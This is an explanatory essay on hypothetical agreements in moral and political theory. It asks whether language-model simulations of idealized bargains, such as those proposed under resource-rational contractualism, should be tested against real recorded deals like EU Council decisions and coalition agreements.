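# Should simulated hypothetical agreements be tested against real ones?

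## Hypothetical agreements and how language models simulate them

Many decisions affect people who cannot be consulted in time. One long-standing way to make such a decision is to ask what those people would have agreed to. A hypothetical agreement is one that the affected parties have not reached but would reach under stated conditions. Philosophers use them to justify constitutions and moral rules, and economists use them to work out how two parties should divide a gain. Some AI researchers now propose that language models could find such agreements by simulating the negotiation.

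A doctor who finds a car crash victim unconscious may operate to save the victim's life, on the presumption that the patient would consent if he could. *Resource-rational contractualism*, a paper by Levine, Chater and colleagues on the psychology of moral judgment, describes an experiment in which somebody can earn a large sum by painting a neighbor's house blue but cannot reach the neighbor to ask. Participants judged the painting acceptable if the painter gave the neighbor a large enough share of the money that the neighbor would have agreed. A model of imagined bargaining fitted their answers better than a model of rule-following or one that only added up everybody's welfare.

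The question of how much the painter and the neighbor would have agreed on has no definite answer until someone specifies the conditions under which they negotiate. A neighbor short of cash might have settled for a tenth of the sum. One who guessed how much the painter stood to make might have held out for half, and a good bluffer for more. A theory's idealized conditions are the ones it stipulates for the negotiation, such as full information, no coercion or equal standing. The main theories stipulate quite different ones.

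### Four sets of conditions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know general economics and psychology but not their own class, talents or idea of a good life. Since they can't tell which principles would favor them, they can't tailor the principles to their own case, and Rawls claims that the fairness of this starting point carries over to whatever they choose. He thinks they would reject maximizing total welfare, because no one has a reason to accept a lasting loss so that others can gain more in total. They would instead choose equal basic rights and allow inequalities only where these also benefit the worst off.

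The veil is meant to remove bargaining leverage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry, Rawls was contrasting his approach with that of John Locke, whose contracting parties know everything about themselves. Under Locke's conditions, women and men without property would probably give up their political rights for the benefits of political society, since the rich can use their "threat advantage" to extract favorable terms. A common objection to Rawls is that a hypothetical agreement cannot bind anybody, because only real agreements create obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that Rawls intended the agreement as a thought experiment for finding out what people's own convictions about fairness commit them to, and never meant it to be binding.

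The Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon drops the veil of ignorance, so people in his theory know who they are. He holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles "that no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed and unforced agreement would rule it out. The theory depends mostly on what counts as reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry, a person cannot reasonably reject a principle that burdens them if every alternative would burden somebody else more. The test compares individuals one to one, so many small complaints cannot outweigh one large one. Objections can also rest on things other than welfare. A person can reject a principle that assigns burdens by race, even if a lottery would assign the same burdens, because the racial principle shows disrespect.

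The German social theorist Jürgen Habermas places his conditions on the conversation. People settle their differences in an idealized dialogue where arguments may sway them but coercion may not. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), sets much weaker conditions. His parties are rational bargainers who want the best terms they can get for themselves, and morality is the set of terms such people would find worth accepting. Unlike Scanlon's parties, they have no independent wish to justify themselves to each other.

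These theories differ in how much of an ordinary negotiation they keep. The painter's case shows this, although Rawls meant the veil for constitutions and economic institutions. Behind a veil, the two neighbors would choose a rule without knowing which of them owned the house. Scanlon would have them compare the owner's complaint about a rule that permits the painting with the painter's complaint about a rule that forbids it. Gauthier would have them bargain over the money. Only Gauthier's procedure looks much like something one could observe two people doing.

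### Fallbacks and the Nash bargaining solution

Haggling between rational parties is also the version that economists can calculate. The calculation starts from each party's fallback, meaning what that party gets if they reach no agreement. Game theory calls the parties' fallbacks, taken together, the disagreement point. The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed two highly rational people who are equal in bargaining skill, can compare their own desires accurately, and each know the other's preferences in full. He showed that, given a few further assumptions, there is exactly one agreement for them to reach. This is the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks:

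maximize (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two parties' utilities from the agreement (numerical measures of how much each party values an outcome), and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities from their fallbacks. The maximum is taken over the agreements that leave neither party worse off than its fallback.

Suppose two people are dividing 100 units. They value each unit equally, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If the first takes x, the product of their shares is x(100 − x). A 90–10 split gives 900, a 60–40 split gives 2,400, and a 50–50 split gives 2,500, which is the maximum, so they divide the units equally.

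Maximizing the product of the parties' gains, rather than the sum or something else, follows from three assumptions Nash made about rational parties. They never settle on terms if other available terms would leave both of them better off. If their situations are symmetrical, they gain equally. And if somebody removes options they would not have chosen anyway, their choice stays the same. The units of utility are arbitrary, so we can rescale each person's utility until the agreement with the largest product gives each of them a gain of 1. No available agreement can then offer gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that agreement, and the agreement at (1, 1) otherwise, would have a product above 1. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a large symmetrical square with the point (1, 1) on its edge. If the whole square were available, the first two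 assumptions would pick out (1, 1). Cutting the square back to the agreements that are available removes only options the parties would not have chosen, so they still choose (1, 1).

The result differs from the one that maximizes total welfare. Levine and colleagues give the example of ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Giving all ten to the second person yields the largest total, $20, but the first person gets nothing and has no reason to agree. The Nash solution gives each person five tokens, for a total of $15. The Nash solution also gives more to a party with a better fallback. This is realistic, but people disagree about whether a moral standard should do the same.

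### Bargaining without a meeting

People seem to act on hypothetical bargains without ever negotiating them. Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues (2014) proposed that many unwritten social rules are virtual bargains, which are agreements that people expect they would make if they bargained openly. Virtual bargaining means working out what the parties would agree to by simulating their negotiation, in a mind or in a machine.

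*Virtual bargaining* (Misyak and Chater, 2014) illustrates it with two players who cannot talk and have to pick the same option. One option pays them 10 and 1, and the other pays them 5 each. The first has the larger total, but both players know that the player getting 1 would never have accepted it, so both pick the second. The formula gives the same result, since the products of the payoffs are 10 and 25 if failing to coordinate pays nothing.

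Misyak and Chater also ran an experiment on a game where this way of thinking makes a different prediction from standard game theory. Two players earn 30 each if both cooperate and 20 each if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 40. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which self-interested players defect. Misyak and Chater added a third move, a booby trap, which works like cooperation but costs 1 unit and inflicts a loss of 100 on a partner who defects. In the standard analysis, nobody buys the trap, because plain cooperation always earns 1 unit more, and both players defect. Two people who could talk would see that if they both bought traps, each would earn 29 and neither could gain by defecting. Participants' choices fitted this imagined bargain rather than the standard prediction.

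Misyak and Chater meant virtual bargaining as a theory of how people actually think. They presumed that whatever influences real bargaining also tends to influence virtual bargaining. If so, virtual bargains are subject to some of the influences that Rawls designed the veil of ignorance to exclude.

Resource-rational contractualism gives virtual bargaining a different role, as one of several shortcuts that approximate an idealized negotiation. Its premise, as *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it, is that the best way to make a decision that affects others is to bring everyone together to negotiate under idealized conditions. That is almost never practical, so people imagine the negotiation, recall how a similar one came out, or follow a rule that stands in for many negotiations at once. "Resource-rational" means that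 they choose among these shortcuts by weighing accuracy against effort.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, recommend the same approach for AI systems. Their example of a rule as a shortcut is a town ordinance against noise after 10 p.m. It is a decent guess at what neighbors would agree to on most nights. On New Year's Eve, when every neighbor has received an invitation to the party and has consented to it, the guess is wrong, and a system that understood what the rule was for would make an exception. Their ideal is the outcome of a negotiation among rational actors with perfect information and unlimited time, free of deception, manipulation and coercion, in which each party does better than its best outside option. They measure how good an arrangement is by its Nash product, and they have the system choose the method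 m (a rule, a simulated bargain or something else) that scores highest on

E[ ∏ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ) ]

where xₘ is the arrangement that the method arrives at, Δuᵢ is the gain it brings to party i, ∏ multiplies those gains together, C is what the method costs in computing, time and inquiries, and E is the average over the system's uncertainty about what people want. The formula is schematic, since a product of utilities and a computing bill have no common unit until somebody supplies one. It does capture the main idea: a simulated bargain is worth its cost when it improves the expected agreement by more than it costs to run. The same paper has a small experiment with prompted language models, and a footnote in which Levine and colleagues allow that one could swap the Nash product for another standard, Scanlon's included.

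Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the framework cannot easily explain many ordinary moral judgments, including those about animals and people not yet born. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues responded to Lloyd and the other commentators by revising parts of the theory and clarifying its limits. A programmer could easily include a future generation in a simulated agreement, but there will never be a real agreement with that generation to compare with the result.

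### How the simulation runs

In one of the test cases that Levine and colleagues wrote for AI agents, an agent has to decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file on a shared drive when nobody can contact the collaborator. Suppose the file holds data for a joint report due tonight, and the collaborator is on a long flight.

The agent begins by modeling each party. It writes a profile of the collaborator that covers why a person might lock such a file, what harm opening it could cause, what the collaborator could gain from the report, and what happens without an agreement, which here is that both researchers miss their deadline. In the fullest version, the agent draws on what it knows about the collaborator. In simpler versions, it fills the gaps with what most people in that position would care about.

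Two copies of a language model can then negotiate, each taking one profile and exchanging messages. One might ask for the data, and the other might object that half of it is unchecked. A single model can also write out both sides in one chain of reasoning, which is closer to what Levine and colleagues did when they prompted models to simulate a negotiation. The method that takes the least computation skips the conversation, and the program picks the option with the largest total benefit. In the method that takes the most, the negotiators reason about each other's reasoning and fallbacks.

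Finally, if the copies agree on terms, for example that the agent may copy one table and must tell the collaborator at once, the agent acts on those terms as if the collaborator had accepted them. If the copies don't agree, the agent leaves the file closed.

Much depends on the instructions in the middle step, which determine whether the simulated collaborator may exaggerate the harm, whether each side sees the other's profile, and whether a party that badly needs a deal gets worse terms as a result. Rawls and Gauthier differ on these same choices, and a programmer who writes "negotiate the best terms you can" has made some of them, perhaps without noticing.

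### Two targets

A simulation's target is the agreement it is meant to find, and the same procedure can serve two different targets. A union's lawyer might simulate next month's wage talks to forecast what the employer will accept. That simulation should include the employer's bluffing and the union's small strike fund, because both will affect the contract, and it succeeds if it predicts the contract correctly.

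Other simulations seek an idealized agreement. When Levine and colleagues told models to simulate a negotiation, they asked for the solution with the most mutual benefit, which is not always the one the parties would reach. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) moves further from real bargaining, with a design for household robots that follows Scanlon. The system generates the reasons each affected person could give for or against an action, and admits a reason only if it is that person's own and anyone else in the same position could also give it. It then checks whether one person's reason outweighs another's, regardless of how many people are on each side. The robot reaches a verdict on the action without predicting what the family would have said.

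The natural test of a forecast is fidelity, meaning how closely the simulation reproduces what real negotiators do or agree to. Researchers can compare its output with observed agreements, which are recorded deals between real parties. Idealized agreements have no such record, because nobody has bargained from behind a veil of ignorance, or with perfect information and unlimited time. Researchers could still compare simulations of idealized agreements with real wage contracts, treaties and legal settlements, which exist in large numbers. If a simulation of an idealized agreement reproduces the deals that real people have struck, does that show that it works?

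## The case for testing simulations against real agreements

Supporters of testing argue that the people in a hypothetical agreement are real, even if its conditions are imaginary. Suppose a language model predicts that the neighbor would have let the painter go ahead for a fifth of the money. That prediction is partly about the neighbor, including how much the color of the house matters to them and how badly they need cash. A theorist may assume that the neighbor has information they lacked or is free of pressure they were under, but has to start from interests that people have. Even Rawls's parties, who know nothing about themselves, rely on general facts about what people need.

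A simulation can get those interests wrong in ways that a record of real deals would reveal. For example, simulated talks between a hospital and its nurses might always end in higher pay, while the contracts that real nurses have signed keep giving up pay for predictable shifts. A weak bargaining position could explain why the nurses got little overall, but not why they used their leverage to get predictable shifts. More likely, the simulated nurses have been given the wrong preferences, and idealizing the conditions around them would carry that mistake into the supposedly ideal agreement.

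Modellers also need evidence that could prove them wrong. Say two teams simulate the painter's case under ideal conditions, and one concludes that the neighbor should get a tenth while the other concludes a half. A critic points out that neighbors in such cases usually settle for about a third. Both teams can answer that real neighbors bluff, know too little and need the money. That may well be true, but any team could give the same answer to defend any number. No observation could then count against their claims, and calling a result "ideal" would mean little more than that the team's program produced it.

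The case for testing doesn't depend on real deals being fair. A defender of the test can grant that the neighbor who took a third was short of cash, and still hold that a team whose result differs from the record should give an explanation that others can check. If poverty accounts for the gap, for instance, the gap should shrink among neighbors who are well off. And if a program can't reproduce a wage settlement from the union's actual strike fund, there is little reason to trust what it produces from an imaginary one.

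### How researchers check social simulations

Social scientists had much the same argument long before language models. Researchers use agent-based models, which are computer simulations of many individuals who each follow their own rules, to study what emerges when those individuals interact. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) write that these models lost popularity in the 2010s, partly because a modeller could adjust them to fit nearly any data. They repeat John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters. The same problem arises when a language model plays a negotiator, because a modeller can reword any phrase of its written persona until the talks come out well.

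Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact as simulated people. In 15 of them every check was subjective, and in 22 all the main evidence was subjective. Subjective checks included asking experts, paid online workers or another language model whether the behavior was believable, and noting that the simulation resembled a familiar social pattern. Most studies relied on a single run. When researchers compared simulated text with human text, the simulated text was usually wordier, more polite and more articulate.

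Believability is an especially poor test of a simulated ideal agreement. If two polite, articulate agents negotiate an even split, a judge who already expects fair negotiations to go that way will find the simulation convincing.

The journal version of the review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), lists minimum requirements for validation. Researchers should check the outcome or mechanism that the model is supposed to inform people about, use evidence from human behavior, and show that the results hold up over several runs. Studies of social media often fail the first requirement. They are meant to find out how a platform's design affects its users, but the researchers check whether the simulated posts read like real posts, which has little to do with when and how users react to each other. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025)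 similarly argues that researchers should limit their claims to what their validation can support, particularly because language-model agents tend to behave less diversely than people.

Recorded deals are attractive as evidence of how people behave. Many are public. The people who made them had something at stake and weren't trying to help or hinder a modeller.

### Predicting European Union decisions

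Political scientists have tested bargaining models against recorded decisions since at least the 1990s. The most ambitious comparison of these models is in *The European Union Decides* (2006), a book by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman and colleagues. It covers 66 proposals for European laws that the Council of Ministers discussed in 1999 and 2000, on matters such as health warnings on tobacco products and funding for student exchanges.

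*Bargaining Power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer, 2010) describes how the researchers built the record. They interviewed more than 150 experts, mostly officials who had watched the negotiations from inside, for an average of 100 minutes each, and identified 162 contested issues. On each issue, the experts put the two most extreme positions at 0 and 100 and placed every government, the European Commission and the European Parliament on that scale. They also rated how much each participant cared about the issue, which political scientists call salience, and located the final outcome and what would happen without an agreement. Ideally, the interview took place before the decision, so that the expert could not adjust the positions to fit the result.

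In the book's concluding chapter, *Evidence with insight*, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén sort the competing models into families. Procedural models treat lawmaking as a game in which the treaties set the moves, and assume each actor uses its turn to get as much as it can. Bargaining models assume the actors settle things informally before the vote, and that the formal rules matter mainly because they determine how much weight each actor carries. Pure bargaining models predicted best and procedural models worst, and models that combined the two did worse the more procedure they contained.

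The winner was the compromise model, which takes one line of arithmetic:

predicted outcome = Σ (pᵢ × sᵢ × xᵢ) / Σ (pᵢ × sᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an actor's position, sᵢ is the salience it gives the issue and pᵢ is its power. The modellers estimated power from voting rules with the Shapley-Shubik index, which reflects how often an actor's votes would turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Suppose a large state with a power of 3 wants the outcome at 0 and gives the issue a salience of 20, while a small state with a power of 1 wants it at 100 and gives it a salience of 90. Their weights are 60 and 90, so the model predicts an outcome of 60, which is closer to the small state's position because that state cares much more about the issue.

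The political scientist Christopher Achen showed that this average approximates the Nash bargaining solution if each party's loss grows with the square of the outcome's distance from its position. When parties have unequal power, the Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, with each gain raised to an exponent equal to that party's power. If failing to agree would be about equally disastrous for everyone, moving the outcome away from a party's position reduces its gain by a small fraction, roughly proportional to its salience times the squared distance. The product is therefore largest where the sum of these losses, weighted by power, is smallest, which is at the weighted average.

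Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén think the compromise model did well because European officials try to reach unanimity even when a majority could legally impose its will. Governments make concessions to whoever cares most about an issue and expect the same treatment later. A model in which actors challenge and threaten each other did only slightly better than the procedural ones. So the observed agreements reflected both power and a habit of accommodation that a theorist working from the treaties alone would have missed.

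For defenders of the test, this is a good example of what it can do. The procedural models were careful and would have seemed plausible to anyone who knew the rules, but comparing them with actual decisions showed that they had left out something important. A simulation of an idealized agreement could have a gap just as large, and people might not notice it without an outside comparison.

The evidence on how much weight to give power is less clear. Schneider, Finke and Bailer used the same 162 issues to compare several versions of the Nash solution, with the median position as a baseline. They set each party's fallback at the utility it could expect by chance, rather than the utility it would have received if the parties had failed to agree.

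| Model | Average error on the 0–100 scale | Exact predictions out of 162 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, adjusted for salience | 19.5 | 31 |
| Nash, unweighted | 21.0 | 33 |
| Nash, adjusted for pressure from national parliaments | 22.9 | 29 |
| Nash, weighted by voting power | 25.5 | 58 |
| Median position | 27.2 | 54 |

Weighting the parties by their votes nearly doubled the number of exact predictions but increased the average error. The vote-weighted model doesn't favor compromise outcomes as the plain Nash solution does, so its predictions were often either exactly right or badly wrong. Whether including power improves the forecast therefore depends on whether exact predictions or a low average error matters more. The salience model also uses voting power, to estimate who gets to make the first offer.

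The two studies also differ on what salience does. In the compromise model, an actor who cares more about an issue gets more of what it wants. Schneider, Finke and Bailer's best model draws on the opposite idea, that an actor who badly wants a deal has to make larger concessions to get it. Both models predicted outcomes fairly well, so accurate prediction alone doesn't show why the parties agreed on what they did. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson's *Bargaining in the European Union* tested models on how individual actors shifted their positions during the talks, which earlier tests had ignored.

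Later work has supported the compromise model. When a critic suggested that errors in the experts' estimates might explain why it outperformed other models, Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) replied that the critic's own result depended on an unrealistic assumption. Franchino and Mariotto (2022), in *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms*, confirmed the model's accuracy on reforms between 1997 and 2013. A procedural model also performed well on those reforms once they treated failure to agree as damaging, so earlier modellers may have underrated the procedural approach because they misjudged what would happen without an agreement.

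One weakness in the record is that the 2006 contest covered only proposals that ended in a decision. It left out those that the Commission withdrew and those still open when data collection ended, which probably include negotiations in which accommodation failed. Another difficulty is that simple rules, such as taking the mean of everyone's positions, often beat models with much more theory behind them. The mean contains no account of bargaining, which may not matter to a forecaster but should matter a great deal to somebody who wants to know whether a simulated negotiation is any good.

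### Simulated coalition talks

The same difficulty arose when researchers used language models for the task. In *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents*, Moghimifar, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to predict what parties agree to when they form a coalition government. They built a dataset called POLCA from election manifestos and coalition agreements in Austria, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal. It covers one two-party coalition from each country, dating from between 2011 and 2013.

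The test used about 18,800 manifesto statements. For each one, a search program retrieved the most similar passages from the coalition agreement, and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the statement as included, partly included or not included. By these labels, about 13% of the statements made it into an agreement whole and another 45% in part. Moghimifar and colleagues did not have political scientists check the labels, so the test relies on GPT-4's reading of the agreements.

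Language models then played the parties. An agent picked a statement, and the two sides negotiated over it for up to three rounds. They could support it, oppose it, propose a new wording, or drop their opposition to one of the other party's statements to bargain for their own. At the end, the program compared the predicted label for each statement with GPT-4's label.

The measure of success was macro F1. For each label, an F1 score combines how often the program is right when it uses the label with what share of the true cases it finds. The macro version averages the three labels' scores equally, so a program can't do well by ignoring the rare one. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing on these statements would score about 31. Agents running on GPT-3.5, the strongest of the three models tried, scored between 36 and 53 depending on the party. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a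 current model would probably score higher.

Even a better score would have to be compared with how well GPT-3.5 does without negotiation. Moghimifar and colleagues made this comparison by giving GPT-3.5 each statement and asking whether it belonged in the final agreement. This classifier averaged 45.7 across the twelve parties, against 46.5 for the negotiating agents, and it did better for five parties. They concluded that a simple classifier fails to capture the dynamics of negotiation. With a gap of less than one point, it seems more likely that the negotiation added little, and that most of the accuracy came from what GPT-3.5 had already learned about European politics. Its training data may even have included the agreements, which had been public for about a decade. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a model that has memorized an event can appear to simulate it.

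The study also used similarity to the real agreement as the agents' reward. The agents received a score for how closely their results matched it, and a written critique based on that score guided their later choices. This is a reasonable way to fit a forecasting tool, but it makes the final score weaker evidence that the agents negotiate as parties do, because they had already received feedback based on the same answers. The feedback may have made little difference, since agents without the learned strategies averaged 44.9, only 1.6 points lower. A more capable model could make much better use of such feedback, which would make a high score harder to interpret.

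Researchers still check simulations against human outcomes. In 2026, *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel) graded a simulated coalition agreement against the one Flemish parties adopted in 2019, and *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric) screened simulated negotiators by comparing their rate of agreement with that of people.

### Forecasts and ideals

All of these researchers wanted to know what real parties do, so their models are meant to match the agreements observed. Achen writes in *Evaluating political decision-making models* that the European Union project aimed to find out how well models predict actual decisions. Moghimifar and colleagues state that they were trying to learn roughly which strategies the parties had used, not which were best.

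A person simulating an idealized agreement can accept every result above and still deny that the same standard applies to their simulation. The literature on validation supports this position. Larooij and Törnberg adopt a definition under which a model is valid if it is accurate enough for its intended purpose. If the purpose is to find out what two parties would accept with full information and equal standing, the 2013 German coalition agreement is a different outcome, reached under different conditions. A forecaster should add voting power to the model if it improves the predictions, but someone simulating Scanlon's parties has no reason to do so, because a complaint does not carry more weight when the person making it controls more votes.

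Even if this reply is right, simulations still need some outside check, because a modeller who simulates an idealized agreement can be wrong about what the parties want. But anyone who proposes real agreements as that check has to explain why a simulation of an idealized agreement should match them.

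## The case that real agreements are the wrong standard

A tenant whose lease runs out on Friday may accept a rent increase that she would refuse if she had another flat lined up. Suppose someone simulates the rent that she and her landlord would agree to as equals. People who reject testing the simulation against real agreements think the simulated rent should differ from the rent she actually accepts, because the real rent reflects her deadline, which the simulation is meant to leave out.

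Critics of this test argue that a theory defines its idealized agreement by removing certain influences that real deals contain. Rawls removes people's knowledge of their own position, and Scanlon removes ignorance and threats. Real landlords and tenants know exactly who they are, and they conceal what they would settle for. The critics conclude that a simulation that reproduces real deals has put back what the theory removed, since it would have reached different terms without those influences.

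This can easily happen when a modeller uses recorded deals to improve a program. Say the simulated tenants keep getting lower rents than real ones. The modeller rewrites the tenant's profile and keeps whatever narrows the gap. Telling the tenant that she has four days to find a home will narrow it, and so will letting the landlord invent a rival applicant. After enough rounds, the program predicts rents well, but the tenant no longer has equal standing. That is the right method for a forecast. Van Mulders and colleagues, for example, deliberately gave the broker in their coalition talks a measure of each party's voting power.

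The last step of the argument holds only where the influences changed the terms. Two well-informed companies of similar size, each with other possible partners, might sign roughly what an idealized bargain would give them, and a simulation could match their contract without any distortion. So the argument safely supports only the claim that a match is not in itself evidence that a simulation has found the ideal agreement. To count a match against the simulation, we would need to know that pressure or bluffing changed the deal in question. Whether a match counts against the simulation also depends on the theory, since an honest haggle between informed people comes much closer to Gauthier's target than to Rawls's.

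### What a hypothetical agreement can justify

Real deals have an advantage that a simulation cannot copy, because people actually made them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), points out that an actual contract is in itself a reason to enforce its terms. Even if someone misjudges her own interests when she signs, her signature is still a strong reason to hold her to the terms. Dworkin writes that a hypothetical contract is not a weaker kind of contract but "no contract at all", so it supplies no such reason.

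Ronald Dworkin gives the example of a poker game in which the players discover, halfway through a hand, that the deck is one card short. One player wants to throw the hand in, but her opponent refuses because he knows he is about to win. She can tell him that he would have agreed to throw in such hands if they had discussed it before the game, and she is probably right. But he didn't agree, so he isn't committed to doing it. Her remark is useful only as a way to point out that the rule is so fair and sensible that nobody without a winning hand would object to it. If he could rebut that argument, the hypothetical agreement would give him no separate reason to throw in the hand.

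Dworkin then changes the reason for thinking that the opponent would have agreed. Perhaps he badly wanted to play, and would have given in if she had insisted on the rule. In that case his hypothetical agreement is no reason to hold him to the rule. If he had actually given in, the agreement would have bound him, because insisting on a rule as a condition of playing is not unfair. But he didn't, and he can say he was lucky that she never raised it.

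This variation matters most for simulations fitted to real deals, since many real deals involve somebody giving in. The tenant who signed the lease owes the higher rent because she signed it. A simulation that reproduces her rent copies the terms but not the signature that bound her to them. Another tenant, who has signed nothing, does not owe that rent merely because a simulation shows she would have been desperate enough to accept it.

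Missing information has the same effect. Dworkin imagines that on Monday he doesn't know the value of a picture he owns and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday, even if everyone is certain he would have accepted that price on Monday. A program trained on Monday's sales would still price the picture at $100.

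Dworkin is criticizing Rawls, whose parties also choose in ignorance. He considers the reply that their ignorance only prevents them from choosing unfair principles. He answers that some people who know their own talents would prefer principles that let them profit more from those talents than Rawls allows. If such principles are obviously unfair, Rawls can rule them out directly, without an imagined choice. If they are not obviously unfair, the ignorance does more than exclude unfair principles, and Rawls has to justify it some other way. Dworkin suggests that the original position is a product of Rawls's deeper theory rather than its foundation.

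If Dworkin is right, the output of a simulated agreement is an argument about fairness. When a program reports that two parties would split their gains 60–40, the relevant questions are why the simulated parties accepted that split and whether their reasons are good. How many real people have split their gains that way is largely irrelevant. Neuman (2026) takes a similar view in *Justice After Identity*, which proposes that language models might approximate the original position because they represent many social identities without occupying any one of them. Neuman describes the original position as a device for justification and treats human preferences as evidence, but not as the final standard. A discriminatory policy would not be just even if a population strongly supported it.

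One objection to this position is that if the reasons alone justify an agreement, one could write them down and skip the negotiation. The best defense of simulating it anyway is that a negotiation can produce reasons nobody had thought of. A simulated tenant might offer to accept the increase if it starts after the winter heating bills, and people can judge that proposal on its merits. But then the simulation is a way of finding arguments, and the agreement it reaches is not itself a reason to accept the terms.

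Reasons are also hard to grade. Neuman warns that language models can produce polished reconciliations where real disagreement remains, because their training rewards a calm, inclusive tone. And the stipulated conditions often don't determine what people would agree to. In Misyak and Chater's example, one option pays the two players 10 and 1, and the other pays them 5 each. Someone behind a veil, with an equal chance of being either player, can expect an average of 5.5 from the unequal option and 5 from the equal one. The economist John Harsanyi held that a rational chooser would maximize the average, which leads to utilitarianism. Rawls's parties would choose the equal option to avoid the risk of getting 1. Harsanyi and Rawls disagree about how to choose under uncertainty, and evidence from real deals would not settle that.

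Researchers who take this side still need something to score against. Levine and colleagues wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face and used their own judgment to label the right answers. In half of the cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models prompted to simulate a negotiation got nearly all 240 cases right, while models prompted to follow rules did badly on that half. Scoring this way avoids the distortions of real deals, but the labels for that half came from the same kind of reasoning that the negotiation prompt asked for. The result is therefore good evidence that models can carry out that reasoning, but much weaker evidence that it leads to the right answers.

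### When a forecast of consent matters

Dworkin makes an exception for emergencies like the unconscious patient's. Whether the patient would consent to a transfusion matters because it shows what he wanted at the time and in the circumstances of the decision, and he loses nothing by not being asked. Rawls, by contrast, applies the choice of the parties behind the veil to people who know far more and may object.

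Many of the cases that interest AI researchers look more like the patient's. The neighbor whose house somebody wants to paint and the collaborator on a long flight are real people with wishes, and a program that gets those wishes wrong has failed them. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, separates two concerns about autonomy. Sovereignty is roughly having the final say over one's own affairs, and nonalienation is roughly living in a way that fits one's deepest commitments. A simulation cannot give the collaborator the final say, but it might still respect her commitments if it represents them accurately. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, defends theories of hypothetical consent against the charge that such consent cannot create obligations, arguing that the charge does not apply to moral theories of this kind.

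The case against testing simulated agreements against real ones is weaker when a simulation stands in for a particular person's consent. Even then, the simulation must reflect that person's wishes, not the terms other people accepted under pressure. A doctor would not give someone a transfusion just because other patients usually sign the consent form when the hospital threatens to discharge them.

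### Three simulators and three targets

A small example shows how much the choice of target matters. Anna owns land and could earn 40 by farming it alone. Ben has no land and would earn nothing alone. If they farm Anna's land together, they will earn 100, and they have to agree on how to divide the earnings. Each values every unit of earnings equally.

In the Nash bargaining solution, each person gets their fallback plus half of what remains. Anna's fallback is 40 and Ben's is 0, which leaves 60 to split, so Anna gets 40 + 30 = 70 and Ben gets 30. This is the bargain that two fully informed people would strike if Anna's better fallback counted.

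Now remove her leverage by setting both fallbacks to zero. The whole 100 is left to share, and they get 50 each.

Their actual deal was 78–22, because Anna bluffed. She told Ben that another farmer had offered her 56, and Ben believed her. A fallback of 56 leaves 44 to share, so the same formula gives Anna 56 + 22 = 78. Ben signed because he would have got nothing without a deal.

Three programs simulate the negotiation, and each produces one of these divisions. The table shows the difference between Anna's share in each program's output and her share in each of three possible targets.

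| Program's output (Anna–Ben) | Gap from the recorded deal, 78–22 | Gap from an informed bargain with leverage, 70–30 | Gap from an informed bargain without leverage, 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78–22 | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| 70–30 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 50–50 | 28 | 20 | 0 |

Each program ranks first on one target. Their ranking on the recorded deal is the exact reverse of their ranking on the bargain without leverage, so a researcher who wanted that bargain but tested against the record would reject the only program that produced it. If the researcher instead adjusted that program until its error against the record fell by half, it would give Anna 64, which is 14 units further from the right answer than before.

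Testing against the recorded deal can also reward a program whose result is worse than the deal itself. Suppose another program exaggerates the bluff's effect and gives Anna 85. Its result is only 7 units from the recorded deal, so it scores better than the program that ignored the bluff and gave her 70.

Levine and colleagues would presumably aim for 70–30. Their ideal excludes deception, which rules out the invented offer, but they measure each party's gain from a baseline without cooperation, so Anna's land still counts in her favor. Someone who thinks her land should give her no advantage would aim for 50–50. Which of them is right is a moral question that can't be settled from the numbers, but both have reason to reject 78–22 as a target.

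The example is tidier than real cases, which helps the argument. It gives everyone's fallbacks and values, so anyone can calculate the ideal divisions without a simulator. With a real Anna and Ben, the 78–22 deal might be the only figure available, which is a large part of its appeal as a standard. A perfect score on one case also doesn't prove much, since a program that always divides everything in half would score zero error on the bargain without leverage, even though it never considers the land.

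### Leaving facts out and assuming false ones

The philosopher Onora O'Neill objected that theorists often add false assumptions when they idealize, whereas the argument so far has considered only leaving facts out. She made the objection in *Constructivisms in Ethics* (1989), which appears in the Aristotelian Society's *Methods in Ethics* (2015). Abstraction, in her sense, means leaving a fact out, so that nothing in the reasoning depends on whether it holds. Everybody does this, and she thinks it is harmless. Idealization means assuming something false about the people concerned, so conclusions that rest on it apply only to people who match the ideal.

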